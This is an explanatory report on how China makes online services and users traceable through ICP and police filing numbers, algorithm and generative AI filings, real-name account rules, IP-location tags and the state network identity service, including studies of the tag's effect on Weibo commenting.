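# China's algorithm registration and the identifier rules that make online services traceable

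## The agencies, the filing procedure and the layers of identifiers

China uses numbers to tie most public online services to a named person or company. The operator of a website, an app, a recommendation algorithm or a generative AI service in mainland China submits information about itself and the service to a government agency. The agency records the information and issues a number, which the operator displays where users can see it. Many services must also verify users' identities before letting them post, though users do not display a number. China extended this approach in 2025 to AI-generated files and in 2026 to AI agents, which plan and carry out actions with some autonomy.

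Kimi, a chatbot from the Beijing company Moonshot, has several of these numbers. Moonshot's *Public Notice of Algorithm and Model Filing Information for Kimi* (2026) lists two. Beijing-MoonShot-20231016 is the number for the large language model behind Kimi, which Moonshot filed as a generative AI service in November 2023. 网信算备110108896786101240023号 is for an algorithm that the company filed in June 2024 under the rules on "deep synthesis", the Chinese legal term for software that generates or alters text, images, sound or video.

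Each website needs its own filing number, shown at the foot of the page. The number for SiliconFlow, a Chinese platform that offers AI models from many developers, is 京ICP备2024051511号-1. Huawei Cloud's *网站备案 常见问题* (2022), a hosting company's FAQ on website filing, explains that the part before the hyphen identifies the operator and the digit after it identifies the particular site. Many sites also show a police number beside the filing number. SiliconFlow's page offers Meta's Llama 3 and Google's Gemma, but its filing number identifies only the Chinese company that runs the page, not the developers of the models.

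Apps built on an existing model can have another kind of number. Alibaba's notice about its chatbot Qwen, *千问算法及模型备案信息说明*, gives the app's number as Shanghai-TongYi-20250512S0081. The underlying models have their own filings.

### Filing, registration and licence

An activity that requires a licence (xuke, 许可) is unlawful until an authority grants one. Filing (bei'an, 备案) is legally weaker. The operator submits required information, and the authority records it and issues a number without formally deciding whether the activity may go ahead. Registration (dengji, 登记) is a lighter local procedure for AI applications built on a model that a company has already filed.

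In 2000 the State Council, China's cabinet, issued measures on internet information services that require sites charging for information to get a licence and other sites to file. They bar anyone who has done neither from running a site. Some operators must also get a sector regulator's approval before they can file. *ICP 备案*, a manual from the hosting company UCloud, lists the fields concerned, which include news, publishing, medicines, finance, games and religion.

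The difference between filing and licensing matters because the Administrative Licensing Law of 2003 restricts who may create a licence. The national legislature and the State Council may do so, but ministries and agencies may not do so through their own rules. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which regulates internet content and data, is such an agency, so its rules on algorithms and generative AI can require filing but cannot create a licence. The law also gives licence applicants a deadline for the decision and written reasons for a refusal, protections that a company waiting for a filing number cannot count on.

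How closely a filing resembles a licence depends on what the operator is registering. Under the provisions on recommendation algorithms, a provider files within ten working days after its service starts, so the algorithm may already be running when the CAC learns of it. Generative AI goes through a stricter procedure, described in *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*, a guide for local companies from the Guangzhou Municipal Industry and Information Technology Bureau. The provider obtains a form from the provincial CAC office, assesses its own service and submits its documents, its list of blocked keywords and its test questions. It also supplies two types of test account, one with moderation filters on and one with them off, so officials can see the model's unfiltered output.

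The provincial office then reviews the documents and runs safety tests. If the service fails, the provider changes the model or the paperwork and resubmits. If it passes, the national CAC repeats the document review and the technical evaluation before it issues a number, and a provider that fails at this stage must start the whole process again. Because officials test the product and can reject it, the process amounts to licensing in all but legal form. Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026), a guide for lawyers, reports that the CAC tends to review products more cautiously when they rely on foreign cloud software or overseas infrastructure, which an office that only kept records would have little reason to do.

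Registration has fewer requirements than filing. It covers services that call a filed model, for instance through a programming interface, and the Guangzhou Municipal Industry and Information Technology Bureau does not require a security assessment report from their providers. Registered services receive a "launch number" such as the one Qwen displays. By 1 November 2025 companies had filed 611 generative AI services and registered 306 applications or features, according to CAICT's *互联网法治研究报告(2025 年)* (2025), a yearly survey of internet law from a research institute under the industry ministry.

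Neither procedure covers every AI system. The legal test is whether a service has "public opinion attributes or social mobilisation capacity", meaning roughly that it could sway what the public thinks or move people to act together. The algorithm filing provision applies only to companies whose services meet this test, although the Guangzhou guide describes filing as a duty of every company that uses recommendation algorithms for the public. The Cyberspace Administration of China's *生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法* (2023), the interim measures on generative AI, also do not apply to companies, universities and research bodies that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public in China.

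### Who controls what

The CAC runs the filing of algorithms and generative AI services and writes most of the rules on online content. It is both a state and a Communist Party body, since its staff also work under the name of the Party's Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission. Companies normally deal with its provincial offices first.

The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT), the telecoms regulator, oversees the older and more physical parts of the internet and keeps the records for websites, apps, domain names and server IP addresses. Its provincial communications administrations check website filings and punish lapses. A website operator must display its filing number, called an ICP filing number, and link it to MIIT's public database. Alibaba Cloud's *Add ICP filing number and copyright notice* warns customers that the provincial administration can order a correction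 if they don't.

The Ministry of Public Security (MPS), the police ministry, keeps a separate register of websites. Huawei Cloud's *备案成功后*, a manual for customers who have completed their ICP filing, lists the police filing as the next step. The ministry's larger role is issuing Chinese citizens' identity cards, so a platform that verifies a user's legal name depends, directly or through an intermediary, on police records.

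These agencies' powers overlap. The CAC issued the generative AI measures together with six other bodies, including MIIT, the MPS and the education ministry. CAICT notes that in July 2025 MIIT put inspecting generative AI providers, and penalizing those that neglect their safety duties, on its own list of enforcement powers. A chatbot company may therefore file its website with both MIIT and the police, file its model with the CAC, and later face inspections by any of the three.

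### From the server to the agent

The identifiers form layers, from the machine that hosts a service up to what the service produces or does. The table gives the main authority for each layer and the rule that established or now governs its identifier.

| Layer | Identifier | Main authority | Rule and year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Server and address | IP address, recorded against its holder | MIIT | IP address filing measures, 2005 |
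| Domain | Domain name, with a verified holder | MIIT | Domain name measures, 2017, replacing those of 2004 |
| Website or app | ICP filing number | MIIT | State Council measures, 2000; extended to apps in 2023 |
| Website | Police filing number | MPS | Measures on the security of international networking, 1997 |
| User account | Verified legal identity behind a public nickname | CAC and MPS | Legislature's decision on network information, 2012; Cybersecurity Law, 2016 |
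| Algorithm | Algorithm filing number | CAC | Recommendation algorithm provisions, 2021 |
| AI service | Filing number or launch number | CAC | Generative AI interim measures, 2023 |
| Generated content | Implicit label in the file | CAC | Labelling measures, 2025 |
| Agent | Agent identity code | National standards bodies; guidance only | GB/Z 185-2026, 2026 |

An implicit label is machine-readable data inside an AI-generated file that gives the provider's name or code and a number for the item. An agent identity code similarly identifies a software agent, a program that can take actions. Its status is much weaker than that of the other identifiers because it comes from a GB/Z document, which is national guidance that nobody has to follow.

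One product can need filings in several layers, and more than one in the same layer. In an example from Chambers, an AI product combines a text generator with search and ranking algorithms. The generator needs a generative AI filing, and the other two components need algorithm filings. ChinaTalk's *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics* describes how Baidu, the search company, holds two algorithm filings for its ERNIE model, one as provider of the consumer app and one as technical supplier to business customers.

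The filing and registration numbers for one product can belong to different companies. Alibaba's notice for Qwen lists a Hangzhou subsidiary as the filer of the main language model, 上海魔搭科技有限公司 in Shanghai as the filer of the image model, and a third firm as the registrant of the app. The app is still registered as Tongyi, although users now know the product as Qwen. Someone who starts from the brand therefore finds three legal entities, and which one is responsible for a particular output depends on the number they follow.

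The layers accumulated over a quarter of a century. The State Council issued its measures in 2000, and the telecoms ministry added detailed rules for filing websites and IP addresses in 2005. The legislature's standing committee imposed real-name checks in 2012, and the Cybersecurity Law, which also requires them, took effect in June 2017. Rules on recommendation algorithms followed in March 2022, on deep synthesis in January 2023 and on generative AI in August 2023. A voluntary state identity service opened under its own measures in July 2025, labelling became compulsory that September, and an amended Cybersecurity Law took effect in January 2026. Rules on AI companions and other services that imitate a human personality came in July 2026. 解, 任 and 周 (2026), three lawyers at the firm Han Kun, write in *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* that the system of AI regulation has largely taken shape with these rules.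 The agent guidance, GB/Z 185-2026, also dates from 2026.

### Anonymity, pseudonymity and traceability

Identification means working out which person, company or thing a name or number refers to. Authentication means checking that whoever claims an identity really holds it. A number in a website's footer provides only identification, since anyone can copy one from another site. The compulsory link to MIIT's database provides partial authentication, because a visitor can look up the number and see whether it belongs to the site they came from.

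Traceability is the ability to link a piece of content or an action to the legally identified person or company behind it. It depends on who is doing the tracing. For example, a police officer who can demand a platform's records may be able to trace a post that other readers cannot.

Anonymity and pseudonymity also depend on the observer. A person is anonymous to observers who cannot link the person's actions to a legal identity. A person is pseudonymous if they act under a lasting name other than their legal one and a record somewhere connects the two. China's Personal Information Protection Law of 2021 makes a similar distinction for data. "De-identified" data cannot identify a particular person without further information, whereas "anonymised" data cannot identify anyone and cannot be restored.

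Ordinary users of Chinese platforms are pseudonymous in this sense. In its 2015 rules on account names, the CAC described the principle as "real name backstage, voluntary in front": users verify their identity with the platform and then choose what other people see. The whole system is based on the assumption that a person may be unknown to the public but not to the service provider or, if it asks, the state. Businesses have less anonymity, because the number they must display leads to a public record of the company's name.

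The state identity service, whose rules the MPS, the CAC and four other departments issued in May 2025, gives users a "network number" and a "network certificate" to prove their identity online. A platform that accepts these can confirm that a user is a real, verified person without receiving their name or identity card number. The state can still identify the user because its service holds the link between these credentials and the user's identity.

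The assumption is weaker when part of a service is abroad. A Chinese app that sends its users' requests to a foreign model may have all its domestic numbers, while the company that trained the model and keeps the logs has filed nothing. Chambers reports that Chinese regulators see this dependence as a vulnerability because the foreign service is outside their jurisdiction. The ICP number has a similar limit, since MIIT requires it only for sites and apps hosted on the mainland.

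## Numbers for websites, servers, domain names and apps

The State Council's Measures on Internet Information Services, *互联网信息服务管理办法* (2000), require a licence for commercial services and a filing for non-commercial ones. Commercial services charge users for information or web page production, while non-commercial services provide publicly available information for free. A subscription database would be commercial, and a manufacturer's pages about its own products would be non-commercial.

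The telecoms authority examines applications from commercial operators. Under the text as amended in 2011, an applicant needs a business and technical plan, safeguards for the site and its users' information, and the sector regulator's consent if its field requires it. The authority has 60 days to decide and must give written reasons if it refuses.

Non-commercial operators submit much less: details of the organisation and the person responsible for the site, the site's address and services, and any approval required for its sector. If the papers are complete, the provincial communications administration must record the filing and issue a number. The Measures give it no power to refuse because it objects to the site. The operator may not charge for its service or go beyond the services it filed, and must report any change to the site's address or services 30 days ahead.

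A further amendment to the Measures took effect on 20 January 2025, according to the law firm Han Kun's list of new regulations for December 2024. In July 2026 the CAC published a full rewrite of the Measures, the *互联网信息服务管理办法（修订草案征求意见稿）* (2026), for a second round of comments, which closed on 2 August 2026. The draft has 94 articles, according to 第一财经's report (2026), compared with 27 in the 2011 text. It would require everyone who runs an internet information service to get approval (hezhun, 核准) from the telecoms authority, and services that count as telecoms businesses would still need a licence. The split between filing and licence stays in place until the State Council adopts a new text.

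How much the new word would change is unclear. MIIT officials were already calling the existing procedure "filing and approval" (备案核准) in 2023, in an explanation printed in the electronics industry newspaper 中国电子报, *着力提升对APP监管效能 促进互联网行业高质量发展* (2023). But Wang Limei, a law professor at China University of Political Science and Law, argued in the state broadcaster's report, 央视新闻's *涉网络AI、未成年人保护等 新管理办法草案征求意见* (2026), that a uniform approval would make sure providers have basic security systems before they start, now that services include apps and agents as well as websites. If officials check those systems first, small free sites would face an examination similar to the one only commercial sites face today.

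### How a website gets its number

Operators rarely deal with the government directly because their hosting companies file for them. The ministry's 2005 measures on filing non-commercial sites, *非经营性互联网信息服务备案管理办法*, last revised in January 2024, let any company that sells network access or data centre space file for its customers. University and research networks may do the same for the sites they connect.

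The operator first fills in the ministry's registration form, and the host then checks the operator's identity. Large hosts usually ask for a business licence or identity card and have the person responsible for the site scan their face with a phone. A host may not legally submit a filing if it knows, or ought to know, that the details are false.

Next, the host sends the form through MIIT's national system to the communications administration of the province where the operator is based. The server's location does not matter at this stage, so a Guangzhou company that rents a server in Beijing files in Guangdong. The administration has 20 working days to issue a number and publish the record if the papers are complete, or to reject the filing and explain why if they are not. Licence applicants similarly get a deadline and reasons.

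Once the site opens, the number goes at the bottom centre of the home page, above the compulsory link.

Hosts also do most of the enforcement, because the measures forbid them to connect an unfiled site. A new customer can rent a server and build a site on it, but the host will not let the public reach it under its domain name until the number is issued. The host must also keep the filing details of every site it connects, and it must cut a site off at once if the provincial administration orders the site to close.

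Enforcing the filing rule through hosts saves the state a lot of work. An official who comes across an unfiled site has to find out who runs it, but the host already has the customer's name, payment details and server. There are also far fewer hosts than websites. Commercial hosts need telecoms licences from the same authorities, so they have much more to lose than one site's fees.

### Reading a number

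The CAC's website has both an ICP filing number and a police number, shown at the foot of its *关于互联网新技术新应用信息服务备案系统上线的通告* (2026), a notice about its new system for filing algorithms and AI services. The table lists them with SiliconFlow's filing number and Baidu's licence number.

| Number | What it is | How to read it |
|---|---|---|
| 京ICP备14042428号 | ICP filing, CAC | 京 stands for Beijing and 备 for filing; 14 is the year, 2014, and 042428 a serial number |
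| 京ICP备2024051511号-1 | ICP filing, SiliconFlow | The same pattern with the year in full; -1 marks one particular site |
| 京ICP证030173号 | ICP licence, Baidu | 证, "certificate", takes the place of 备 |
| 京公网安备11040102700108号 | Police filing, CAC | 公网安备 marks a police network security filing; the digits begin with 11, the national code for Beijing |

The first character gives the province. For an ICP filing, this is where the operator is based, which may be far from the server. The character after "ICP" shows whether the operator made a filing or obtained a licence.

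The suffix also shows the type of service. A website's suffix is a plain digit, while an app's ends in A (as in -2A), a mini-program's in X and a quick app's in K. Mini-programs run inside another app, such as WeChat, and quick apps run on a phone without installation. Readers can find an operator's other filed services by searching for the main number without the suffix.

The ICP number on the CAC's page links to the front page of MIIT's filing site, where the visitor has to search for the record. The police number's link contains the 14-digit record code, so it refers to one entry in the police register.

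### Servers and domain names

A website filing identifies a site's operator, but police or regulators often start with only an IP address, the numerical address of a machine on the network. MIIT keeps a separate record of IP addresses. Under its 2005 measures, the organisations that hand out addresses, chiefly telecoms operators and large hosting companies, must report which blocks of addresses they hold and which customers use them. The public does not see any number from this filing.

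MIIT keeps the address records in the same national system as the website and domain name records, so officials can compare the three. If a site's filing names one company but the address belongs to another company's customer, they have reason to ask questions. The records often match imperfectly for innocent reasons, since one server can hold many sites and a large site can run on servers in several cities.

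The July 2026 draft would require access providers to verify an address's filing before connecting it, and would bar them from serving an address whose recorded holder is missing or false. The current filing measures already apply to sites that have no domain name and that users can reach only by typing the IP address, so an operator cannot avoid filing by doing without a domain name.

Companies that sell domain names must verify each buyer's identity under MIIT's 2017 domain name measures, so each name has a known holder. Since 2018, MIIT has also required website operators to own the domain names their sites use. The July 2026 draft would put this ownership rule into the State Council's Measures. It would also require operators to change or cancel a website's record when its domain name expires or passes to someone else.

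China had 31.87 million domain names in June 2024, including 19.56 million ending in .cn, according to the official national survey reported in *我国网民规模近11亿人* (2024), an article in the Qingdao newspaper 青岛早报. This total differs from the number of filed websites because many holders never use their names and others point them at servers abroad. Identity checks on domain names therefore reach some people whom the website filing misses, but they establish only who holds the name.

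### The police filing

The police register is older than MIIT's. Since 1997, the MPS has required operators to file within 30 days after connecting to the network. They file with an office that the provincial police designate, and they display the number they receive.

The timing of the police filing makes it weaker than MIIT's in one respect. An operator needs its ICP number before the host will connect the site, but it makes the police filing once the site is running, when the host has no automatic reason to stop it. A site can lawfully operate for a month without a police number, and after that someone has to notice that the number is missing.

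The July 2026 draft would keep the 30-day deadline and the separate number, and would require access providers to help their customers file. It would not merge the police register with MIIT's. The draft makes the telecoms authority responsible for market entry and network resources, and the police responsible for cybercrime and public order online, so each agency has its own use for a record. Operators would still have to give much the same details to both agencies and keep both records up to date.

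### Apps

For many years the filing system dealt mainly with websites. The Measures of 2000 cover any service that provides information over the internet, including apps, but Mondaq's *China Sets Filing Requirements for Smart Phone Applications* notes that the authorities had concentrated their enforcement on sites. That changed with Article 23 of the Law on Combating Telecom and Online Fraud, in force since December 2022, which requires apps to have a licence or a filing from the telecoms authority.

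The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) put this into practice in the summer of 2023 with its *Notice on the Record-filing of Mobile Internet Apps*. The ministry relies on many companies to carry it out. The notice is addressed to the provincial administrations, and then to telecoms operators, access providers, data centres, content delivery networks (which store copies of a service close to its users) and app distributors.

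The procedure for apps follows the one for websites. The developer enters its details and passes an identity check, and then either its host or an app store submits the filing to the administration of the province where the developer is based. A developer that has already filed a website adds only the information about the app. If the material is complete and accurate, the administration issues a number within 20 working days and tells the developer by text message or email. The older measures for websites require only that the material be complete. The developer must show the number prominently in the app, and the store must show it beside the listing.

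The notice applies to apps that connect to the internet and provide information services in China, according to the international law firm Norton Rose Fulbright (2023). It covers mini-programs and quick apps, which users open without downloading anything from an app store. Under this wording, a calculator or game that never goes online should not be covered.

Unfiled apps face more obstacles than unfiled websites because hosts must not give them network access, app stores must not distribute them, and phone makers must not preinstall them. Apple now also asks developers for the filing number in its mainland China store. A developer who avoids one of these companies is likely to be stopped by another. For example, a developer who bypasses the stores by offering an app on its own website still needs a server, and a mainland host will refuse to connect it.

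MIIT gave existing apps until the end of March 2024 to file and scheduled inspections for April to June. New apps had to file before they started operating. Winston & Strawn's *Mobile Apps Seeking to Operate in China Must Conduct Filings* (2023) advised clients to treat the filing as a "pseudo-approval process". The term fits the filing's effect, since an app without a number has few lawful ways to reach users. However, the notice asks for verified identity, network resources and a description of the business, and does not require a review of the code or of how the app behaves.

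### Services hosted abroad

The filing measures treat a service as being in China if an organisation or individual inside the country provides information through a website. The definition doesn't mention where the server is, so read literally, it would include a Shanghai company whose site runs on a server in Singapore.

In practice, the ICP filing requirement depends on where the server is, because mainland hosts must refuse to connect unfiled sites. A host in Singapore has no such duty. Hong Kong and Macau also count as outside the mainland for this purpose, as Norton Rose Fulbright notes of the app notice, so a site hosted there can operate without an ICP number.

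The state can still block a site hosted abroad at the border. The July 2026 draft would confirm that the authorities may take "necessary measures" against people and organisations abroad whose content harms China's security or public interests. It would also bar anyone from knowingly supplying tools or services to people who obtain blocked information for others. These powers can keep a site from mainland users, but they do not identify who runs it.

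Some foreign operators file anyway because traffic across the border can be slow and unreliable. A company that wants its site to load quickly in China will want a mainland server or content delivery network, and either one requires a filing. A foreign company usually files through a mainland subsidiary or a local partner, so the number can be traced to that firm rather than to the foreign company.

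### When the record is wrong

A filing is accurate when the administration records it, but after that its accuracy depends largely on the operator. The operator has to report changes in advance, cancel the filing on the day the service ends, and log in once a year for an online review. A company that has gone out of business or forgotten its site may do none of these things, and the record may then name someone who no longer controls the site.

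The July 2026 draft suggests that its drafters see outdated records as a problem. A company that takes over a service through a merger or acquisition would have to update the approval. Operators would have to cancel approvals for services they no longer run, and the authorities would cancel telecoms licences that their holders had left unused for two years. The rule on expired domain names addresses the same problem. Most of these provisions still depend on operators to report changes.

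Borrowed identities are harder to catch because the record may look perfect. A host can confirm that a business licence is genuine and that the person scanning their face is the one named on the form. It is much less likely to discover that the person lent their name to someone else, or that the company exists only to hold the filing. Hosts must not submit details they know, or ought to know, are false, but this rule helps little when every document is genuine.

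Zhi Zhenfeng, a legal scholar at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, told CCTV News (央视新闻) that offenders often carry on through a new shell company. Closing one site and cancelling its number does little to stop them, since they can file again under another name. The draft would create a national list of seriously untrustworthy operators, whom the authorities could restrict or ban from running internet services. The list would need to name the people behind the companies, because they could otherwise avoid it by setting up another shell.

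Two drafts from 2026 would also make lending a name unlawful. The draft Measures would prohibit using false or stolen identities to provide or use internet services, and helping others to evade identity checks. The police ministry's draft law on cybercrime, which it opened for comment early in the year, would forbid interfering with or undermining real-name registration systems, according to LexisNexis' *MPS Seeks Comments on the Law* (2026), a legal news summary. Both would give the police a clearer charge to bring once they have found the lender. Finding the borrower would still take an investigation, probably beginning with payments and login records, because the filing leads only to the lender.

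## Real-name rules for users and accounts

The real-name rule identifies the users of online services, as filing numbers identify the companies behind them. Under Article 26 of the Cybersecurity Law, a provider must obtain a user's true identity before supplying internet access, phone lines, domain names, or services for publishing information or sending messages, and may not serve anyone who refuses. CSET's *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China* (2026), an English translation of the current text, gives the penalties in Article 64. Regulators first order a provider to correct the violation. If it refuses, or the case is serious, they can fine it 50,000 to 500,000 yuan and close its site or revoke its licence. They must also fine the managers responsible 10,000 to 100,000 yuan each.

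The rule was Article 24 until 1 January 2026, and older guides still cite it by that number. The number changed because the legislature inserted two articles earlier in the law, including Article 20 on artificial intelligence, which Library of Congress' *China* (2026) describes.

People in China therefore cannot generally assume they are anonymous online. They can read a news site without logging in, but a telecoms operator has checked the identity of the subscriber whose connection they use. To post a comment, they must also identify themselves to the platform.

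### From local experiments to a national law

Cities tried real-name rules before the national legislature did. Hangzhou adopted a regulation in 2009 that required people to give their real identities before they posted on forums or blogs, but it stalled soon after it took effect. A single city could do little about anonymous posting, since its residents could post on sites run from elsewhere.

Beijing had more leverage because several of the largest microblogging companies were based there, including Sina, the owner of Weibo. In December 2011 the city required microblog operators to verify everyone who wanted to post, and gave them until 16 March 2012 to verify existing users. People who did not register could still read posts. Other cities, including Guangzhou and Shenzhen, introduced similar rules. Sina told its American investors in spring 2012 that it had not managed to verify all its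 users and might face penalties.

The standing committee of the national legislature extended the real-name rule to the whole country on 28 December 2012, in a decision on protecting network information. Article 6 covered internet access, phone lines and services for publishing information. The Cybersecurity Law of 2016 added domain names and instant messaging, and introduced fines for violations.

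### How a platform verifies a user

Most accounts depend on a phone number. MIIT has required telecoms operators to check an identity document for each new phone customer since September 2013, and to match the customer's face with the document since December 2019. When the customer later opens a social media account, the platform sends a code to the phone for the customer to enter.

The verification code proves only that the user controls the phone. The platform has the phone number and the telecoms operator has the name registered to it, so neither company needs to hold the full link between the account and the person, but the police can ask both. Under the CAC's 2022 provisions on account information, a platform may also verify a person by identity card number, or an organisation by its unified social credit code, the number the state assigns to every registered company.

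Identity checks are stricter for some services. Livestreaming platforms must verify hosts against their identity documents, and online games must connect to a state system that identifies players under 18 so that companies can limit their playing time.

Phone checks have a weakness that officials call "real name but not the real person" (实名不实人): the number is registered to one person, but someone else uses the account. People rent or sell accounts, lend SIM cards to friends, or register with SIM cards meant for devices such as vending machines and water meters. These accounts pass the check, but an investigator who traces the number finds the wrong person.

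### Which names the public sees

The CAC's 2015 rules let users choose their display names, within limits. Users may not impersonate government bodies, news organisations or other people, and platforms must check names, profile pictures and descriptions for prohibited content.

Under the 2022 provisions, an organisation's account must also match the organisation's real identity, and a person who states a profession must practise it. Accounts that publish to the general public must display their operator's details, including contact information and, for organisations, the social credit code.

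In 2023 the largest individual accounts lost much of their choice over whether to show their owners' real names. In July the CAC issued a notice on "self-media", the Chinese term for individuals and small teams that publish like news outlets. On 31 October Weibo, WeChat, Douyin and other major platforms announced that they would show the real names of popular self-media accounts. The platforms set thresholds of 500,000 or one million followers and focused on accounts covering subjects such as politics, finance, the military and current affairs. Some platforms said they would reduce the reach and income of accounts that refused.

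This went further than Article 26, which requires users to identify themselves to a provider but not to publish their names. Real names could make influential writers more careful about accuracy, but they also expose those writers to harassment from strangers, a risk that the "voluntary in front" principle had let them avoid. Most users have far fewer than 500,000 followers and kept their pseudonyms.

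### The location tag

The main platforms now display a location derived from each user's IP address, whatever name the user chooses. They show the province for people in mainland China and the country or region for people elsewhere. The CAC proposed this in draft rules in October 2021. Weibo introduced it for posts about the war in Ukraine on 17 March 2022 and extended it to all posts and comments on 28 April. Other platforms soon followed, and the 2022 provisions made the display compulsory when they took effect that August.

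A province tag is too broad to identify an ordinary person, but it can help someone who already has a few suspects. Officials said the tag would help readers judge a claim by showing where it came from, and would make it harder for people abroad to pose as locals.

Luo, Liu and colleagues tested part of the first reason in an experiment with college students. The location shown beside a post influenced whether the students thought the post was authentic, but it made no difference whether that location matched the place where the student had long lived. The experiment shows that readers use the tag, but not whether the tag makes their judgments more accurate.

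### Effects on speech

Researchers have studied the registration rule less than the location tag. For *Assessing Censorship on Microblogs in China* (2013), King-wa Fu, Chung-hong Chan and Michael Chau collected 111 million Weibo posts from the first half of 2012, a period that includes the Beijing deadline. They concluded that registration might have stopped some users from writing about social and political subjects.

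It is unclear whether the real-name rule made Weibo users write less about politics, because other events at the time could have had the same effect. Bo Xilai, a senior Party leader, fell from power in the same week as the registration deadline, and Weibo's censors were busy with the scandal. At the end of March the authorities also made Sina and Tencent suspend comments for three days. In addition, Sina had not verified all its users.

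The location tag gave researchers a cleaner test because Weibo introduced it for everyone at noon on 28 April 2022, with 16 minutes' notice. *User Location Disclosure Fails to Deter Overseas Criticism but Amplifies Regional Divisions* (Yang and Xu, 2025) uses data from a system that was already monitoring 165 large government and media accounts for another project. The system recorded each new post and its top 20 comments every five minutes for a day, then daily for ten more days, so it caught many comments before censors could delete them. For about 12 hours after the change, Weibo mistakenly showed locations on older comments too, so the researchers could see where people who had commented before the change were writing from.

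Yang and Xu used an interrupted time series, which estimates the trend on each side of a cutoff and measures the jump between them. The table gives the average number of top comments per post.

| Commenters | Posts about | Before | Just after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users abroad | International affairs | 0.41 | 0.78 |
| All users in China | A Chinese province | 8.21 | 0.42 |
| Users from other provinces | A Chinese province | 6.10 | 0.42 |
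| Users from the same province | A Chinese province | 1.85 | 0.15 |

Users abroad briefly commented more on international posts, then returned to their earlier level. In China, comments on posts about particular provinces almost disappeared, while comments on national and international subjects held steady. The share of critical comments on provincial posts also fell, mainly because outsiders had supplied much of the criticism.

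Yang and Xu attribute the fall more to other users than to fear of the state. After the change, replies with regional insults rose sharply, almost entirely between users from different provinces. In one exchange, a user in Fujian brought up stereotypes about gangsters in the northeast, and others answered with remarks about Fujian's fraudsters. Yang and Xu argue that if people had mainly feared punishment, they would have been most careful about their own province, where local officials could reach them.

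The figures support the peer-pressure argument less firmly than a summary of the study suggests. SCCEI's *User Location Disclosure Fails to Deter Overseas Criticism but Amplifies Regional Divisions*, a Stanford brief, describes the fall in commenting among local users as smaller than the 93% fall among outsiders. It was smaller in absolute terms, but a drop from 1.85 to 0.15 is 92%, so commenting initially fell at almost the same rate in both groups. Local users came back sooner, and this recovery, together with the rise in hostile replies, is better evidence for peer pressure than the initial fall.

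The finding that comments fell is more robust. It held for time windows from 8 to 120 hours, and the researchers found no similar drop when they tested other dates as if the change had happened then. But they studied only the most visible comments under official accounts, over three weeks, and did not record reposts.

*Location, Location, Reaction* (Li, Xu and Guo, 2026) fills part of that gap. It analyses more than 160,000 Weibo comments from before and after the same change, using a regression discontinuity design, which also compares behaviour on either side of a cutoff. Negative comments became less common under government accounts and more common under other accounts, particularly in reposts. The University of Rhode Island's article on the study, *Professor Xu examines the effects of mandatory IP disclosure on online criticism*, describes criticism moving to places that the authorities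 watch less closely.

Both studies found that the tag reduced criticism where officials were most likely to see it. It is doubtful that people became less critical overall, since some of the criticism evidently moved elsewhere. Neither study measures the effect of backstage registration, which was in place before the tag. People who had accepted that the state could identify them might still have minded strangers knowing their province.

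### The state identity service

The national network identity service changes who verifies users' real identities. Under the Measures on the National Network Identity Authentication Public Service, in force since 15 July 2025, anyone with a valid Chinese identity document can apply. So can foreigners with permanent residence and holders of certain permits for residents of Hong Kong, Macau and Taiwan. Parents or guardians apply for children under 14.

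The user proves their identity once, through the service's app, and receives a network number and a network certificate. The number is a string of letters and digits that corresponds to the person but contains none of their details in readable form. The certificate is a digital credential that carries the number and other identity information, also in a form the platform cannot read.

When the user registers with a platform that accepts the certificate, the platform asks the state service to check it. If the law requires the platform to verify users but not to keep their identity details, the service may return only the result of the check. If a law requires the platform to keep them, the service may supply the minimum necessary with the user's consent. The service can also tell a platform whether someone is a child or elderly, so the platform can meet its duties towards them.

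Once a platform has accepted a certificate, it may not demand the user's identity details in readable form unless a law requires them or the user agrees. The state service must store important data and personal information in China.

An earlier draft of the measures said that the number would correspond "one to one" with a person's identity information. The final text omits "one to one", which may allow several numbers per person, such as one for each platform, but the measures do not require this. This matters for privacy because companies that received the same number could use it to match their records of one person.

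### Voluntary use and take-up

Nobody has to apply for a certificate, and platforms do not have to accept one. Platforms that accept certificates must give equal service to people who verify themselves in other ways, and government departments must keep their existing verification methods available.

The state still promotes the service heavily. In a report on its first year, the police ministry's network security bureau counted 25 laws, rules and policy documents that mention it, including eight from the past year that mention it or encourage organisations to prefer it. One of the eight is a set of rules on companies that manage and distribute online creators' content. According to Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital regulation, the CAC and four other bodies adopted these rules in May 2026, and they include a requirement to identify users.

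By July 2026, 40 million people, roughly 4% of China's internet users, had obtained a digital identity. Nearly everyone else still relies on phone numbers and identity cards. The service had performed 280 million authentications, about seven for each person enrolled, and more than 400 organisations had connected over 530 apps, mini-programs and websites to it. The app had 90 million downloads, so many were either repeat downloads or by people who had not finished enrolling.

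People could soon use the certificate in much of daily life, though few do so yet. WeChat, Weibo, Taobao, Douyin and the six largest state-owned banks offer login through the service, according to 法治日报's *《国家网络身份认证公共服务管理办法》实施一周年 全国已有4000万人申领国家网络身份证* (2026), an article in the justice system's daily newspaper. Registration systems for civil service examinations have also begun to connect.

### Privacy from companies, visibility to the state

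One argument for the service is that too many companies now hold identity data. Under the older method, a user may give a name and identity card number to dozens of platforms, and a leak at any one of them can expose these details to fraudsters. 法治日报 reports that, with the service, visitors to some tourist sites can buy tickets and enter without the operator collecting their names, and passengers on airlines trialling the service can book without typing in their identity details.

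Zheng Fang, a professor at Tsinghua University's artificial intelligence institute, told state media that the number holds no information, that the information is stored on the state platform, and that each authentication works only once, so a copied credential would be useless. 羊城晚报, a Guangzhou newspaper, printed these remarks in July 2026.

Critics object to this concentration. In a Weibo post that later disappeared, Lao Dongyan, a law professor at the same university, compared the 2024 draft to installing a monitor on everyone's online activity. Under the older method, an investigator who wants to know which services a person uses has to ask many companies. A central service that answers all of those companies' queries could see which company asked about whom, and when.

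Under the measures, the service may collect only the information that authentication requires, and it needs a person's separate consent to use that information for anything else. But the limits on use and disclosure both allow exceptions under other laws, and network operators must already help the police and state security agencies with investigations. The measures set no fixed period for keeping records, and the service must state the period in its user agreement.

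Some of this exposure results from design choices. Engineers can build a credential so that its issuer never learns where the holder uses it, and some proposals for telling people from AI systems take this approach. The Chinese measures do not require it. In November 2026 the CAC and ten other agencies published rules on recognising "distributed digital identities" across systems, People's Daily Online reported. The term usually describes credentials that people hold themselves and present directly, which can reduce the need for central queries. How far the Chinese version does so depends on how the agencies implement the rules.

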